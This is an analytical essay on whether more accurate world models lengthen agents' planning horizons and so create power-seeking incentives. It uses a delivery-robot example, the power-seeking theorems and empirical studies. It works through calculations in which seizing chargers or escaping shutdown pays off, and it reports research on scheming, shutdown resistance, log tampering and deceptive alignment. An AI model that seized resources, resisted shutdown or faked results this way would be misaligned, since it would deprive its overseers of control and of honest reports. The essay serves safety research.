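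A second theorem covers myopic agents, which Richens and colleagues define as agents whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. Such an agent can be optimal even if its behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities. The proof constructs one that would be optimal whatever the probabilities were. Short-sighted agents therefore don't need a world model, unlike agents that are competent at long goals.

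Premise 4 requires the reverse implication, that an accurate model leads to long plans, and the theorem doesn't prove it. An agent could have an excellent world model and use it only for the next ten minutes. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it. Depth also doesn't measure time, since one sub-goal may take a minute or a month.

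The result does suggest a different reason to expect accurate models and long plans together. If developers train agents to complete long chains of sub-goals, the agents will acquire accurate knowledge of the world because they need it to succeed. In this case, training for long plans improves the model, so developers don't need a better model first. The original proof covers only environments that are finite, unchanging and fully visible to the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims a similar result for agents that see only part of their surroundings.

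### Language-model agents and longer tasks

Language-model agents, which write code, use tools and browse the web, usually have no separate world model whose rollouts anyone could count. The best-known evidence about how long a task they can complete comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It also estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019.

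The newest figures are less certain. METR (March 2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, corrected its method, which cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR (May 2026) warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It also described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. The trend is clearly upward, but the tests can no longer reliably measure the best models' time horizons.

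These time horizons don't measure how far ahead an agent plans. A person might need a day to correct 400 addresses in a spreadsheet, but an agent may finish in a few minutes, and it needs no foresight because it can fix each address without thinking about the next. An agent that cared about results ten years away could still fail at a ten-minute task for lack of skill. A long software project probably does need some planning, since an early decision about its structure can make later work easier or harder. METR's figures don't separate this planning from the ability to keep working without a serious mistake.

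Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show how much the ability to avoid mistakes could explain. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability a, and one mistake ruins the task. It completes t steps with probability a^t, so the longest task that it completes half the time has

ln 0.5 / ln a

steps. At 99% accuracy this is 69 steps, at 99.5% it is 138, and at 99.75% it is 277. Each halving of the error rate doubles the length of the task, although a test of single steps would hardly register the last improvement. Steady doubling in task length is therefore compatible with ever smaller gains per step, and with no change in how far ahead the model looks.

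They also tested models on a task that required no planning. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn it received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had no space to reason before answering, even the best model, which had 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Larger models generally went more turns without a mistake, although the smaller ones also had all the information the task required.

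The error rate also rose as the task went on. The more wrong totals the researchers inserted into the record of earlier turns, the more mistakes the models made later. A world model goes wrong in a similar way when it receives its own flawed predictions. Making the models larger didn't fix the problem, but letting them reason before answering did. When the researchers asked for many steps in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. GPT-5, then a leading model, managed over 2,100.

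Better execution can still give an agent reason to plan further. Suppose the delivery robot has a distant objective, with γ = 0.999, but any serious mistake permanently disables it. The robot then collects a reward t steps away only if it survives all t steps, which happens with probability a^t, so the reward's weight is γ^t × a^t, or (γa)^t. The chance of failure has the same effect as extra discounting, and the effective horizon becomes 1/(1 − γa).

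| Accuracy per step | Effective horizon at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 91 steps |
| 99.9% | 500 steps |
| 99.99% | 909 steps |

As mistakes disappear, the horizon approaches the 1,000-step limit set by γ. An agent that can repair its mistakes starts with less of this extra discounting. An agent that learns from reward would adjust by itself, because long plans that used to fail would start to earn reward. The robot would come to favour actions that take hours to produce a net benefit, such as a detour to a better charger, even though its designers had changed neither γ nor its world model.

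## How a longer planning horizon can produce long-horizon incentives

A robot that gives up deliveries now to make more later may detour to a better charger, which harms nobody, but it may also find it worthwhile to keep other robots away from that charger. Premise 5 is that planning further ahead creates incentives like this, and a small calculation shows when it does.

### When control is worth the wait

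Suppose each step is an hour and the robot normally delivers one parcel an hour. It could instead spend five hours taking over every charger in the district, delivering nothing in the meantime. After that it would never have to queue, and would deliver two parcels an hour from then on. The two plans are worth

keep working: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

take control: 2γ⁵ + 2γ⁶ + … = 2γ⁵/(1 − γ)

Control is worth more than working when 2γ⁵ is greater than 1, which happens when γ is above about 0.871, an effective horizon of about 7.7 hours. At γ = 0.8, working is worth 5 and control is worth 3.3, but at γ = 0.99, working is worth 100 and control is worth 190.

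Now suppose the firm judges the robot over an evaluation horizon of 100 hours, and the planning horizon follows the illustrative rule √n/10.4, where n is the number of samples of each state-action pair. The planning horizon passes 7.7 hours at about 6,500 samples, and the robot then switches from working to going for the chargers, although nobody has changed its objective. The rule comes from a loose bound, so the exact number means little, but the switch happens at some number of samples whenever the planning horizon grows far enough.

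The crossing point depends on how much control increases the reward and how long it takes to gain. If gaining control takes d steps and multiplies the reward by m, it gives a higher discounted reward when mγᵈ is greater than 1, where γ is the discount factor.

| Time to gain control | Reward afterwards | Effective horizon needed | Samples of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 10 times as much | 2.7 steps | 800 |
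| 5 steps | Twice as much | 7.7 steps | 6,500 |
| 20 steps | Twice as much | 29 steps | 93,000 |
| 100 steps | Twice as much | 145 steps | No number is enough |

The last prize is out of reach because the evaluation horizon is only 100 steps. But a tenfold prize five steps away attracts an agent that most people would call short-sighted.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* does the same sum for escaping human control. An agent earns r per step, but humans shut it down with probability p at each step. It can also pay a cost C and miss one step's reward to remove that threat for good. The two options are worth

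cooperate: r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

take over: −C + γr/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, cooperating is worth about 50r and taking over is worth 99r − C, so the agent does better by taking over unless C exceeds about 49 steps' reward. If C is zero, the critical discount factor is 1/(1 + √p). For p = 0.01 this is 0.909, an effective horizon of 11 steps, and an agent with a shorter horizon would not give up even one step's reward to be safe from shutdown. For p = 0.25 the critical horizon is only three steps. The model assumes that every takeover succeeds, which makes taking over look more attractive than it would be to an agent that might fail.

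A short horizon doesn't stop an agent from avoiding shutdown when it can do so without giving up any reward beforehand. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an optimal agent resists shutdown whenever continuing is worth more to it than stopping, with no minimum value of γ required. If the robot can ignore an off command without losing any reward and is about to hand over a parcel, it has a reason to ignore the command even at γ = 0.

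### Four robots with the same choice

A better world model may or may not lead a robot to take control of the chargers, depending on why the robot left them alone before. The four robots below all face the original choice, in which taking control requires five hours and doubles the robot's deliveries afterwards.

| Robot | With a poor model | With an accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Objective at γ = 0.99, planning horizon tuned to the model | Keeps working | Takes control |
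| Objective at γ = 0.8 | Keeps working | Keeps working |
| Objective at γ = 0.99, planner fixed at γ = 0.8 | Keeps working | Keeps working until its designers lift the limit |
| Objective at γ = 0.99, values learned without a model | Takes control once experience has taught it to | The same |

The argument is about the tuned robot. With 2,700 samples of each pair, its best planning horizon is five hours, so it plans at γ = 0.8 and delivers parcels. Its objective already favours taking the chargers by 190 to 100. Only model error keeps the robot from acting on that, so a more accurate model is enough to change its behaviour.

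For the robot whose objective has γ = 0.8, control is worth less than working, and a perfect forecast would confirm this. A better model could still change the robot's behaviour by revealing a quicker route to control. If the robot could gain control in three hours, control would be worth 5.1 and working 5. The content of the reward also matters. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that even an agent with γ = 0 has the same best actions as a far-sighted one if each immediate reward includes the far-sighted value of the next state.

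The third robot behaves like the second, but its designers judge it at γ = 0.99, and by that measure it scores 100 when it could score 190. They had no reason to lift the limit when the robot's model was poor, but with a good model, a single trial without the limit would show them the higher score. The limit must also cover the value function, since a robot with short rollouts but values learned at γ = 0.99 would head for the chargers anyway.

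Better models don't affect the robot that learns without one, which must gain control by accident before it can learn to seek it. If it chooses at random between two options each hour, it will make the right five moves in a row once in 32 attempts on average. It would probably learn within a few hundred attempts, perhaps long before anyone had an accurate model of the district. If control took 20 moves, the chance of success on each attempt would be about one in a million.

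### The power-seeking theorems

The charger example uses numbers chosen to make control beneficial, so it can't show how common such incentives are. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied how often power is useful to an agent when its reward could be almost anything.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they take the best score an agent could get from a given state and average it over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off for good has a power of 1/2, the average reward of the off state. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards.

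The proofs work by swapping rewards between states. Suppose one road leads to a single parking place and a second road leads to a choice of two. Whenever the single place has the highest reward, swapping its reward with one of the other two makes the second road the better choice. The second road is therefore better under at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the first. This is what "most" means in the paper's claim that "most" reward functions favour power.

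How much this depends on a long horizon varies by theorem. Some of the results hold for every γ, but they require one action to lead to a copy of everything that the other leads to, a symmetry the paper calls hard to satisfy. The shutdown result applies to many more environments, but it concerns agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, which corresponds to γ = 1. Rewards along the way don't affect that average, so only where the agent ends up matters. The off state is one place to end up, and staying on usually leaves many others available.

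In a simple case, the robot can either switch itself off or pass k stops, one an hour, and then settle in any of nine places. Each stop, each place and the off state has its own random hourly reward between 0 and 1. Staying on is then the better choice with probability 0.5 + 0.4γᵏ. With 20 stops, this probability is 50% at γ = 0, 55% at γ = 0.9 and 83% at γ = 0.99, and it approaches 90% as γ approaches 1. A longer horizon therefore makes avoiding shutdown optimal for more of the possible rewards, as Premise 5 requires.

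Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also show that the choice with more power isn't always the better one. In one of their examples, one road leads to three destinations and has a power of 3/4, while another leads to two and has a power of 2/3. Yet the first road is best for only a third of the reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest.

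An appendix to the paper gives an example of how a better world model can change which choice gives an agent more power, even when its reward stays the same. The agent can go left, towards two destinations, or right, towards three, but two of the three on the right can each be reached only by one particular action out of an astronomical number. An agent that knows nothing about the environment acts at random and has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it knows how to reach the three easy destinations, and to 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. Going left gives it more power while it knows only the easy three, because two of them are on the left, but going right gives it more once it knows all five.

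### Trained agents and typical goals

Real agents are rarely optimal, and designers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both points and say their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), replaces the optimality requirement with the condition that changing some parameter, such as the reward, can redirect the agent's choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. For example, a rule might pick A if its parameter, a number from 1 to 6, is 1, and B otherwise. This rule optimises nothing, but it picks B for most numbers. The theorem does not cover a rule that picks A whatever the number is, or a trained agent whose habits no longer respond to its reward.

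The objection about typical goals is harder to answer. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. They prove that an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces the choice in a new situation. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, and real training may strongly favour some of these goals, including ones that make shutdown acceptable.

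An incentive to avoid shutdown is also different from an incentive to overpower people. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that Turner and colleagues infer the second from the first without extended argument. The inference would hold if an agent saw disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent its shutdown, but it might find that hiding a copy of itself, or simply being useful, is enough. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power is useful for many goals but questions how well this predicts what an agent will do, because often none of its options clearly offers more power than the others. The prediction is stronger where an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

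What an agent would gain under its own reward function is better evidence of its incentives than the number of possible reward functions that favour an action. The robot would take the chargers because controlling them doubles its deliveries after five hours, whatever most other reward functions would favour.

### New goals and old ones

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates what an agent wants from what it believes. A function U assigns a value to each possible future over a stated horizon, and a model M assigns each future a probability. An action has instrumental value if it raises the expected value of U under M. Improving the agent's world model changes only M, while acquiring a new goal changes U.

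The tuned robot never acquires a new goal. From the start, its objective gave weight to parcels 100 hours away, although part of that objective lay outside the robot, in the procedure its designers used to choose the planning horizon. An inspector who studied the robot at 3,000 samples would see it working hard and making no attempt to take over the chargers. If the inspector then watched only for changes in the reward, they would have no warning of the takeover.

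An agent can also acquire a goal that makes its planning horizon irrelevant. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward function rewarded reaching the top of the ladder because success usually followed. The trained agent climbed to the top and stayed there. If the robot's reward function likewise rewarded holding chargers, the robot would favor holding them even at γ = 0.

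Training could lengthen an objective in other ways. "Deliver parcels" may be an easier rule for a network to learn than "deliver parcels until midnight". A firm might also score its robots by the day, but copy the software of the month's best performers to the rest. This selects for robots that sacrifice today's deliveries for next week's. Neither effect requires a better world model, and a better model needn't cause either.

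Premise 5 therefore holds for agents that already have long-term objectives, but it needs an additional claim for other agents. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues separately that many goals give an agent reason to seek power and that training would reinforce such goals. Better forecasts support the claim about seeking power by showing an agent how to use it, but they don't directly support the claim about training.

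It is unclear which group language models belong to. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found that the models they tested discounted the future several times less steeply than humans do, but this preference was unstable across contexts. A model that acts on a distant goal in one conversation may show no sign of one in the next.

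### Experiments on horizons and power-seeking

The most direct evidence on horizons comes from Farquhar and colleagues, who compared training for immediate reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. They prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode, while an agent trained for immediate reward has an incentive to control only the current ones. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so easy that almost any program would pass. It earned high reward, but its programs did badly on separate, stricter tests. The model trained for immediate reward earned less but wrote better programs. The experiment lasted only two steps and measured cheating rather than the pursuit of resources. It also made the model myopic by changing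 its objective, so it did not test myopia caused by errors in an agent's world model.

Giving an agent a long-term goal can make it much more likely to scheme, meaning to pursue misaligned aims covertly. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents in 400 scenarios, each with a harmless short task that the agent could complete honestly. The experiment varied whether the agent also had a long-term goal, whether it faced pressure or received hints, and how closely it was monitored. The long-term goal had the largest effect and sharply raised the rate of scheming in all five agents, though some schemed even without it. But the goals came from a list of power-seeking motives such as self-preservation and influence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a distant goal from that of a dangerous one. The researchers also kept a scenario only if at least one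 model had schemed in it, so the overall rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

Tests of shutdown don't always involve a long horizon either. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on scheming, describes a test in which models were solving a series of maths problems and were told partway through to shut down. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. Finishing a few more problems is a short-term goal, and interfering with the command had little downside for the models. This resembles the case of the robot that ignores an off command because it is about to deliver a parcel.

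In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a trained "child" agent can stop the "mother" that supervises it from interrupting by switching her off. It does this when its reward for caring for her is too small relative to its own reward. The critical ratio of the first reward to the second was 0.8165 in the training environment. According to the paper's formula, this ratio rises towards 1 as the discount factor γ does, so a more far-sighted child needs a larger reward for care to leave the mother on. In the simulations, the child switched the mother off often under some training methods and almost never under others.

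More training doesn't reliably produce more instrumental behaviour, such as self-preservation or resistance to oversight. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan and Tanwisuth (2026) followed the language model OLMo-3 through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The share of responses showing instrumental behaviour rose from 25.0% to 46.1% after about 200 steps, then fell to 11.8% by the end. The study compared stages of training, and a model's planning horizon may or may not change between them.

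Other researchers have varied time horizons without measuring power-seeking. *CEO-Bench* (2026) shortened its company simulation to 50 days, a tenth of the usual length, and every model still ended with less cash than it started with. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) changed a language model's internal signals to make it favour either smaller, sooner rewards or larger, later ones. This shifted its choices strongly in both directions, and moderate steering improved its score on a travel-planning test. Researchers could use the same method to test whether a model steered towards the distant future also schemes more when its knowledge and instructions stay the same.

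None of these experiments varies the accuracy of an agent's world model while holding its objective fixed, and there seems to be no published experiment that does. The claim that better models lead to power-seeking therefore rests on theory and indirect evidence. Researchers could first test it in a small grid world. They could give agents an objective at γ = 0.99 and a shared resource that takes several steps to seize, choose the planning horizon by cross-validation, and record how often the agents seize the resource as their data increase. Comparing them with a second group that has the same models but a planning γ fixed at 0.8 would show whether any change came from the longer horizon or the better models.

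## Whether long-horizon incentives need accurate long-range prediction

The robots in the charger example faced a simple future in which five hours' work permanently doubled their deliveries. In a real district, a rival firm might open its own chargers, the council might fine the robots' owner, or customers might move away. Some researchers doubt that any model could forecast such events years ahead. If they are right, better world models may never make elaborate long-range schemes worthwhile. Others reply that an agent can have reason to seek power without knowing how it will use it.

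### Barak and Edelman's argument

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman question whether an AI that can carry out strategies over years could take control from humans. They accept for the sake of argument that someone will build such an AI, and they expect AI to surpass people in many technical and creative fields.

They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with software or a bridge design. A long-term goal needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. Picking stocks today to maximise next week's return is short-term, while raising a company's market value over the next decade is long-term. Taking over the world is also long-term, since it might require founding companies, winning political campaigns and hiding laboratories.

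In their view, AI can take control only if two hypotheses are true. The first is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist. The second is that in several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. They include the second because a hostile AI would not face humans as they are today. It would face humans with short-term AIs that find security flaws, harden software and watch other AIs. Barak and Edelman make six claims against this second hypothesis:

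1. The further ahead a decision reaches, the less extra skill at processing information improves it.
2. Engineers may be able to extract powerful short-term components from a long-term system.
3. Data and computing power may limit performance, so an AI couldn't improve itself indefinitely by rewriting its code.
4. When a reward comes only after many steps, the signal that training relies on may shrink exponentially with the number of steps.
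5. Developers will therefore build powerful AIs using short-term training objectives.
6. Such training won't reliably produce a long-term goal unless that goal is linked to success at the short-term objective.

They illustrate the first claim with weather forecasting. A sophisticated forecast is far better than a simple one for a few days, but the advantage shrinks until neither does better than the historical average. Similarly, a detailed model of the delivery district might predict tomorrow's orders far better than an experienced clerk, but for a particular Tuesday three years from now, both would do best to predict the seasonal average.

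Barak and Edelman compare two ways to run a company. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the managers could check that reasoning and measure the result. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy justified only by an enormous tree of moves and countermoves, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen. The board would have to trust it for years without being able to check its reasoning. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, because real events are much less predictable than games.

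This argument is about whether a long-term AI would have a decisive advantage. Premise 5 requires only the weaker condition that an incentive exists. When a reader pointed out that human-level planning might be enough for large-scale deception, a co-author of the essay replied that such an AI would be one more deceptive, power-seeking actor in a world that already has them. That AI would be less alarming than an unbeatable one, but it would still have long-horizon incentives.

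### The evidence from human leaders

Barak and Edelman support their first claim with the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, economists about 1.0, and mayors about 0.6. The chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85, although they earned three times as much as the doctors. If fast information processing were the key to long-range leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, roughly three standard deviations above average.

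Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called this the weakest point of the essay in his comments on it, and Edelman agreed that it might be. Tests measure only some kinds of ability, experience also matters, and companies don't always pick the best candidate. The same data also show scores rising with firm size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average for firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 for the largest group. Ability may therefore matter for leadership, even if it matters less than in medicine.

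Another difficulty is that people differ from each other much less than a future AI might differ from all of them. Barak and Edelman don't expect a second leap like the one from other animals to humans. They argue by analogy with computers, which can all run the same programs once they pass a certain threshold, given enough time and memory. In the discussion they conceded that they couldn't rule out such a leap. The Swedish scores are weak evidence on this question because they cover only the human range.

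### Chaos and human behaviour

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) make a more general case. They imagine an AI with unlimited thinking power, bound only by the laws of physics, and ask which tasks it couldn't do much better than people. Some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, are so easy that people already play them almost perfectly. Others, such as forecasting a chaotic system far ahead, are so hard that even this AI would do badly. In pinball, for example, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so even a thousandfold better measurement would extend a forecast by only about four collisions.

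There may be similar limits on predicting human behaviour. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically. Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole magnifies tiny uncertainties until they change what a person does. Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of human behaviour are likely to be inherently unpredictable, which would make it harder for an AI to gain precise, long-term control over someone.

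They accept that the statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable, but in some systems these change unpredictably too.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that this kind of argument would also rule out human planning, yet humans make plans and carry them out in a world full of chaotic systems. Showing that an AI could do little better would require showing that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, which is hard to reconcile with the further human progress that most people expect. The objection refutes the claim that AI can't exceed human ability, but it doesn't show how much remains to be found.

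An agent can also make a system more predictable by controlling it. Rapid vibration, for example, can hold a double pendulum upright when it would otherwise swing chaotically. A good pinball player similarly tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it. In the discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one reader noted that people cope with weather largely by preparing for whatever comes.

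Another reader pointed out that opponents can use control too. If they react faster than the AI, they can cancel its small pushes, and they can make some decisions at random to be harder to predict. The AI's influence may also fade when it loses contact. If it needs to keep correcting a person's behaviour, a holiday out of its reach might undo its work. Poor prediction makes control harder, but it also gives an AI that depends on constant correction more reason to stay switched on and connected.

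### Forecasting contests in 2025 and 2026

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many real-world tasks have a high "irreducible error" that no amount of skill can remove, and that humans are already close to this limit in some of them. They make the testable prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

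AI forecasters have improved quickly since then. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes a typical one as a general-purpose model with a program that guides it through a long research process. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recalls writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

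The clearest trend is in contests on the forecasting site Metaculus, where AI systems have narrowed the gap with professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. Four of the professionals still did better than every individual AI system in the summer contest. In September 2026, an AI won a separate competition, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

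The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would do now. It says the results are more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI outperforming them.

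Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has barely held so far. The scores are consistent with a ceiling near the human level, but also with steady improvement that has only now reached that level. The next few contests should help distinguish between these explanations.

Results from the Metaculus Cup will be less informative about planning over years, because its questions cover events within a single season and its entrants don't try to influence the outcomes. A planner has to know what will happen if it acts, including how people will respond. Still, the Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Barak and Edelman could accept this result and still expect the advantage of greater skill to disappear over longer periods.

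### How short-term training could produce long-term goals

Barak and Edelman's fourth, fifth and sixth claims don't depend on the limits of forecasting. If each action has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.5% of attempts reach a reward 50 steps away. Developers therefore have a practical reason to train AIs on short tasks with quick feedback.

They also doubt that such training would make an AI sacrifice one task for the next. They imagine a programming AI that also writes the tests for its future work. It could write a faulty test, accept a low score now, and collect high scores later, but they argue that it wouldn't, because training rewarded each task separately. The experiment by Farquhar and colleagues is consistent with this. Their model learned to write easy tests when its reward covered both steps, but not when it was trained for immediate reward.

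Christiano agrees that AI's comparative advantage will probably be in short, well-defined tasks. His main objection is that Barak and Edelman consider only one way for long-term AIs to become dominant, which is that people want their help with long-range plans. He describes two other ways, neither of which requires the AI to plan better than people over long periods.

In the first example, a company trains an AI to write software. Experts could review the code without running it, but running it usually gives a better idea of how good it is. So the company scores each program by the computing resources it uses and by what users report in the first hour. This rewards good software, but it also rewards software that hides faults, alters logs or fakes user reports.

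Weeks later, the company notices that users aren't coming back and works out what happened. It labels those programs as failures and trains the AI on them. The AI might learn not to tamper, or it might learn only to avoid tampering that the company will discover within weeks. In the second case, the AI cares about what happens weeks after it finishes a task, which nobody intended. If the company later catches slower forms of tampering and trains against those, the AI can come to care about outcomes even further ahead.

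Selection can have the same effect. Christiano imagines that 95% of AIs have short-term goals and 5% have long-term ones. The 95% tamper whenever it raises their score in the first hour, so the company eventually catches them and gets rid of them. The 5% behave well because they expect tampering to be caught. The company is left with the AIs that have long-term goals, and may wrongly think it has removed the dishonest ones.

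The company has lengthened the evaluation horizon, so the AI's objective is no longer myopic. This process can start without a better world model. The AI has to anticipate what the company will find out, but ordinary human judgement may be enough for that.

Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40% chance of a significant tampering problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time. Edelman replied that hiding nearly every trace would be very difficult. He also expected companies to take tampering seriously, since an AI that fakes results would hurt them much as a dishonest employee would. Christiano thought companies would probably adopt a simple fix if one existed. If none existed, he feared competition would push them to train away whatever failures they could see.

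Barak suggested giving different AIs their own measurable objectives, such as making a website faster or finding bugs. Christiano expected companies to do this too, but he wasn't sure people could settle disputes between AIs that knew far more about the subject than they did. Whether people can do so seems to be the central disagreement. If people can reliably check short-term work, they have little need to score it by what happens months later.

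Christiano's other route is deceptive alignment. An AI that happens to acquire a long-term goal during training has a reason to score well, because a low score might lead training to change that goal. Many long-term goals would produce this good behaviour, so training has no obvious way to remove them. He gave this a 25% chance of becoming a serious problem that resists simple fixes, soon enough to be relevant. Edelman thought that an AI aiming directly at the short-term objective would usually learn it better. He added that the deceptive alignment hypothesis fails unless deception happens extremely consistently. Christiano replied that occasional deception would still be dangerous if developers couldn't tell which AIs were deceptive.

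### A resource that helps in nine futures out of ten

An agent with long-term goals may not need detailed forecasts to pursue them. Money, access to computers and continued operation are useful for many purposes, which is the idea behind the theorems of Turner and colleagues. An agent can therefore value them without knowing what will happen.

Suppose the delivery robot faces ten equally likely futures, such as one where a bridge closes and another where a factory opens, and can't tell which is coming. It has time to make only one preparation, and must give up one delivery now to do so. It can secure a spare charger, which will bring two extra deliveries in nine of the futures and none in the tenth, where a power cut makes every charger useless. Or it can prepare for one particular future, which will bring six extra deliveries if that future arrives and none otherwise.

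| Choice | Average gain if the robot can't predict the future | Gain if it knows which future is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the spare charger | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 1 in nine futures, −1 in the tenth |
| Prepare for one future | 0.1 × 6 − 1 = −0.4 | 6 − 1 = 5 |

The robot that can't predict the future takes the charger. It only needs to know that spare chargers usually help, which it could learn from far less data than it would need to forecast a bridge closing. With perfect foresight, it would ignore the charger and prepare for the future it foresaw. In this example, it switches to preparing for the future it predicts once its forecasts are right a little under a third of the time.

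Better prediction can therefore make a general-purpose resource less attractive, just as people need smaller savings when they know what their expenses will be. The effect wouldn't always be this strong, because a robot with more time might do both, and some resources, such as money, also help with specific preparations.

The robot must still value later deliveries. The charger is worth securing if the extra deliveries come within 58 steps at γ = 0.99, or within five steps at γ = 0.9. A short planning horizon would still protect people here, but the unpredictability of events alone is no reason for designers to choose one, since the robot needs only the right probabilities.

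The example also assumes that the robot keeps the charger and that nobody objects. If another robot might take the charger before it is needed, securing it is worthwhile only if the chance of keeping it is above 56%. Even if the robot is sure to keep it, the firm might notice and withdraw the robot for a while, losing another 20 deliveries. The average gain disappears once the chance of withdrawal reaches 4%. The robot therefore needs a good estimate of what its owners will do, even if it knows nothing about bridges and factories. To gain control of a whole district, it would need similar estimates about rivals, customers and the council.

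Poor prediction may therefore protect people less than it seems to. Suppose the real chance that the firm withdraws the robot is 50%, but the robot, using a poor model, estimates it at 2%. The robot takes the charger, even though this reduces its deliveries by 9.2 on average. The bad forecast makes the attempt more likely to fail but doesn't prevent it, and a failed attempt can still do harm.

Better prediction may add less danger than it seems to. With an accurate model, the robot would see the 50% chance and leave the charger alone. The firm could also use better models to anticipate the robot, as Barak and Edelman expect humans to do with their short-term AIs. But if there is one day a month when nobody is watching, the robot may learn that from an accurate model too. It might then make fewer attempts but succeed in a larger share of them.

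## Whether horizons can be kept short once models are accurate

A firm that doesn't want its robot to seize chargers can cap the robot's planning horizon, however far ahead its model can predict. While the model is poor, the cap does little harm to the robot's performance and may even improve it. As the model gets better, the cap reduces performance more, and the firm needs a reason other than performance to keep it.

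### The price of a cap

In the earlier worked example, an agent could lose at most 100 points over an evaluation horizon of 100 steps. The table shows Jiang and colleagues' upper bound on the loss of each of three planners. One looks 10 steps ahead, another looks 100, and the designers of the third choose whichever horizon gives the lowest bound for the data they have.

| Samples of each state-action pair | Capped at 10 steps | Always 100 steps | Horizon tuned to the data |
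|---|---|---|---|
| 10,900 | 95 | 500 | 95 (10 steps) |
| 100,000 | 91.7 | 165 | 85 (30 steps) |
| 1,090,000 | 90.5 | 50 | 50 (100 steps) |
| 10,000,000 | 90.2 | 16.5 | 16.5 (100 steps) |

With 10,900 samples, no other horizon gives a lower ceiling than the capped one, and the 100-step planner's ceiling is too high to guarantee anything. With 1.09 million samples, the capped planner's ceiling is 90.5, while a longer horizon could lower it to 50. More data cannot bring the capped planner's ceiling below 90, because 90 points of it come from ignoring later rewards.

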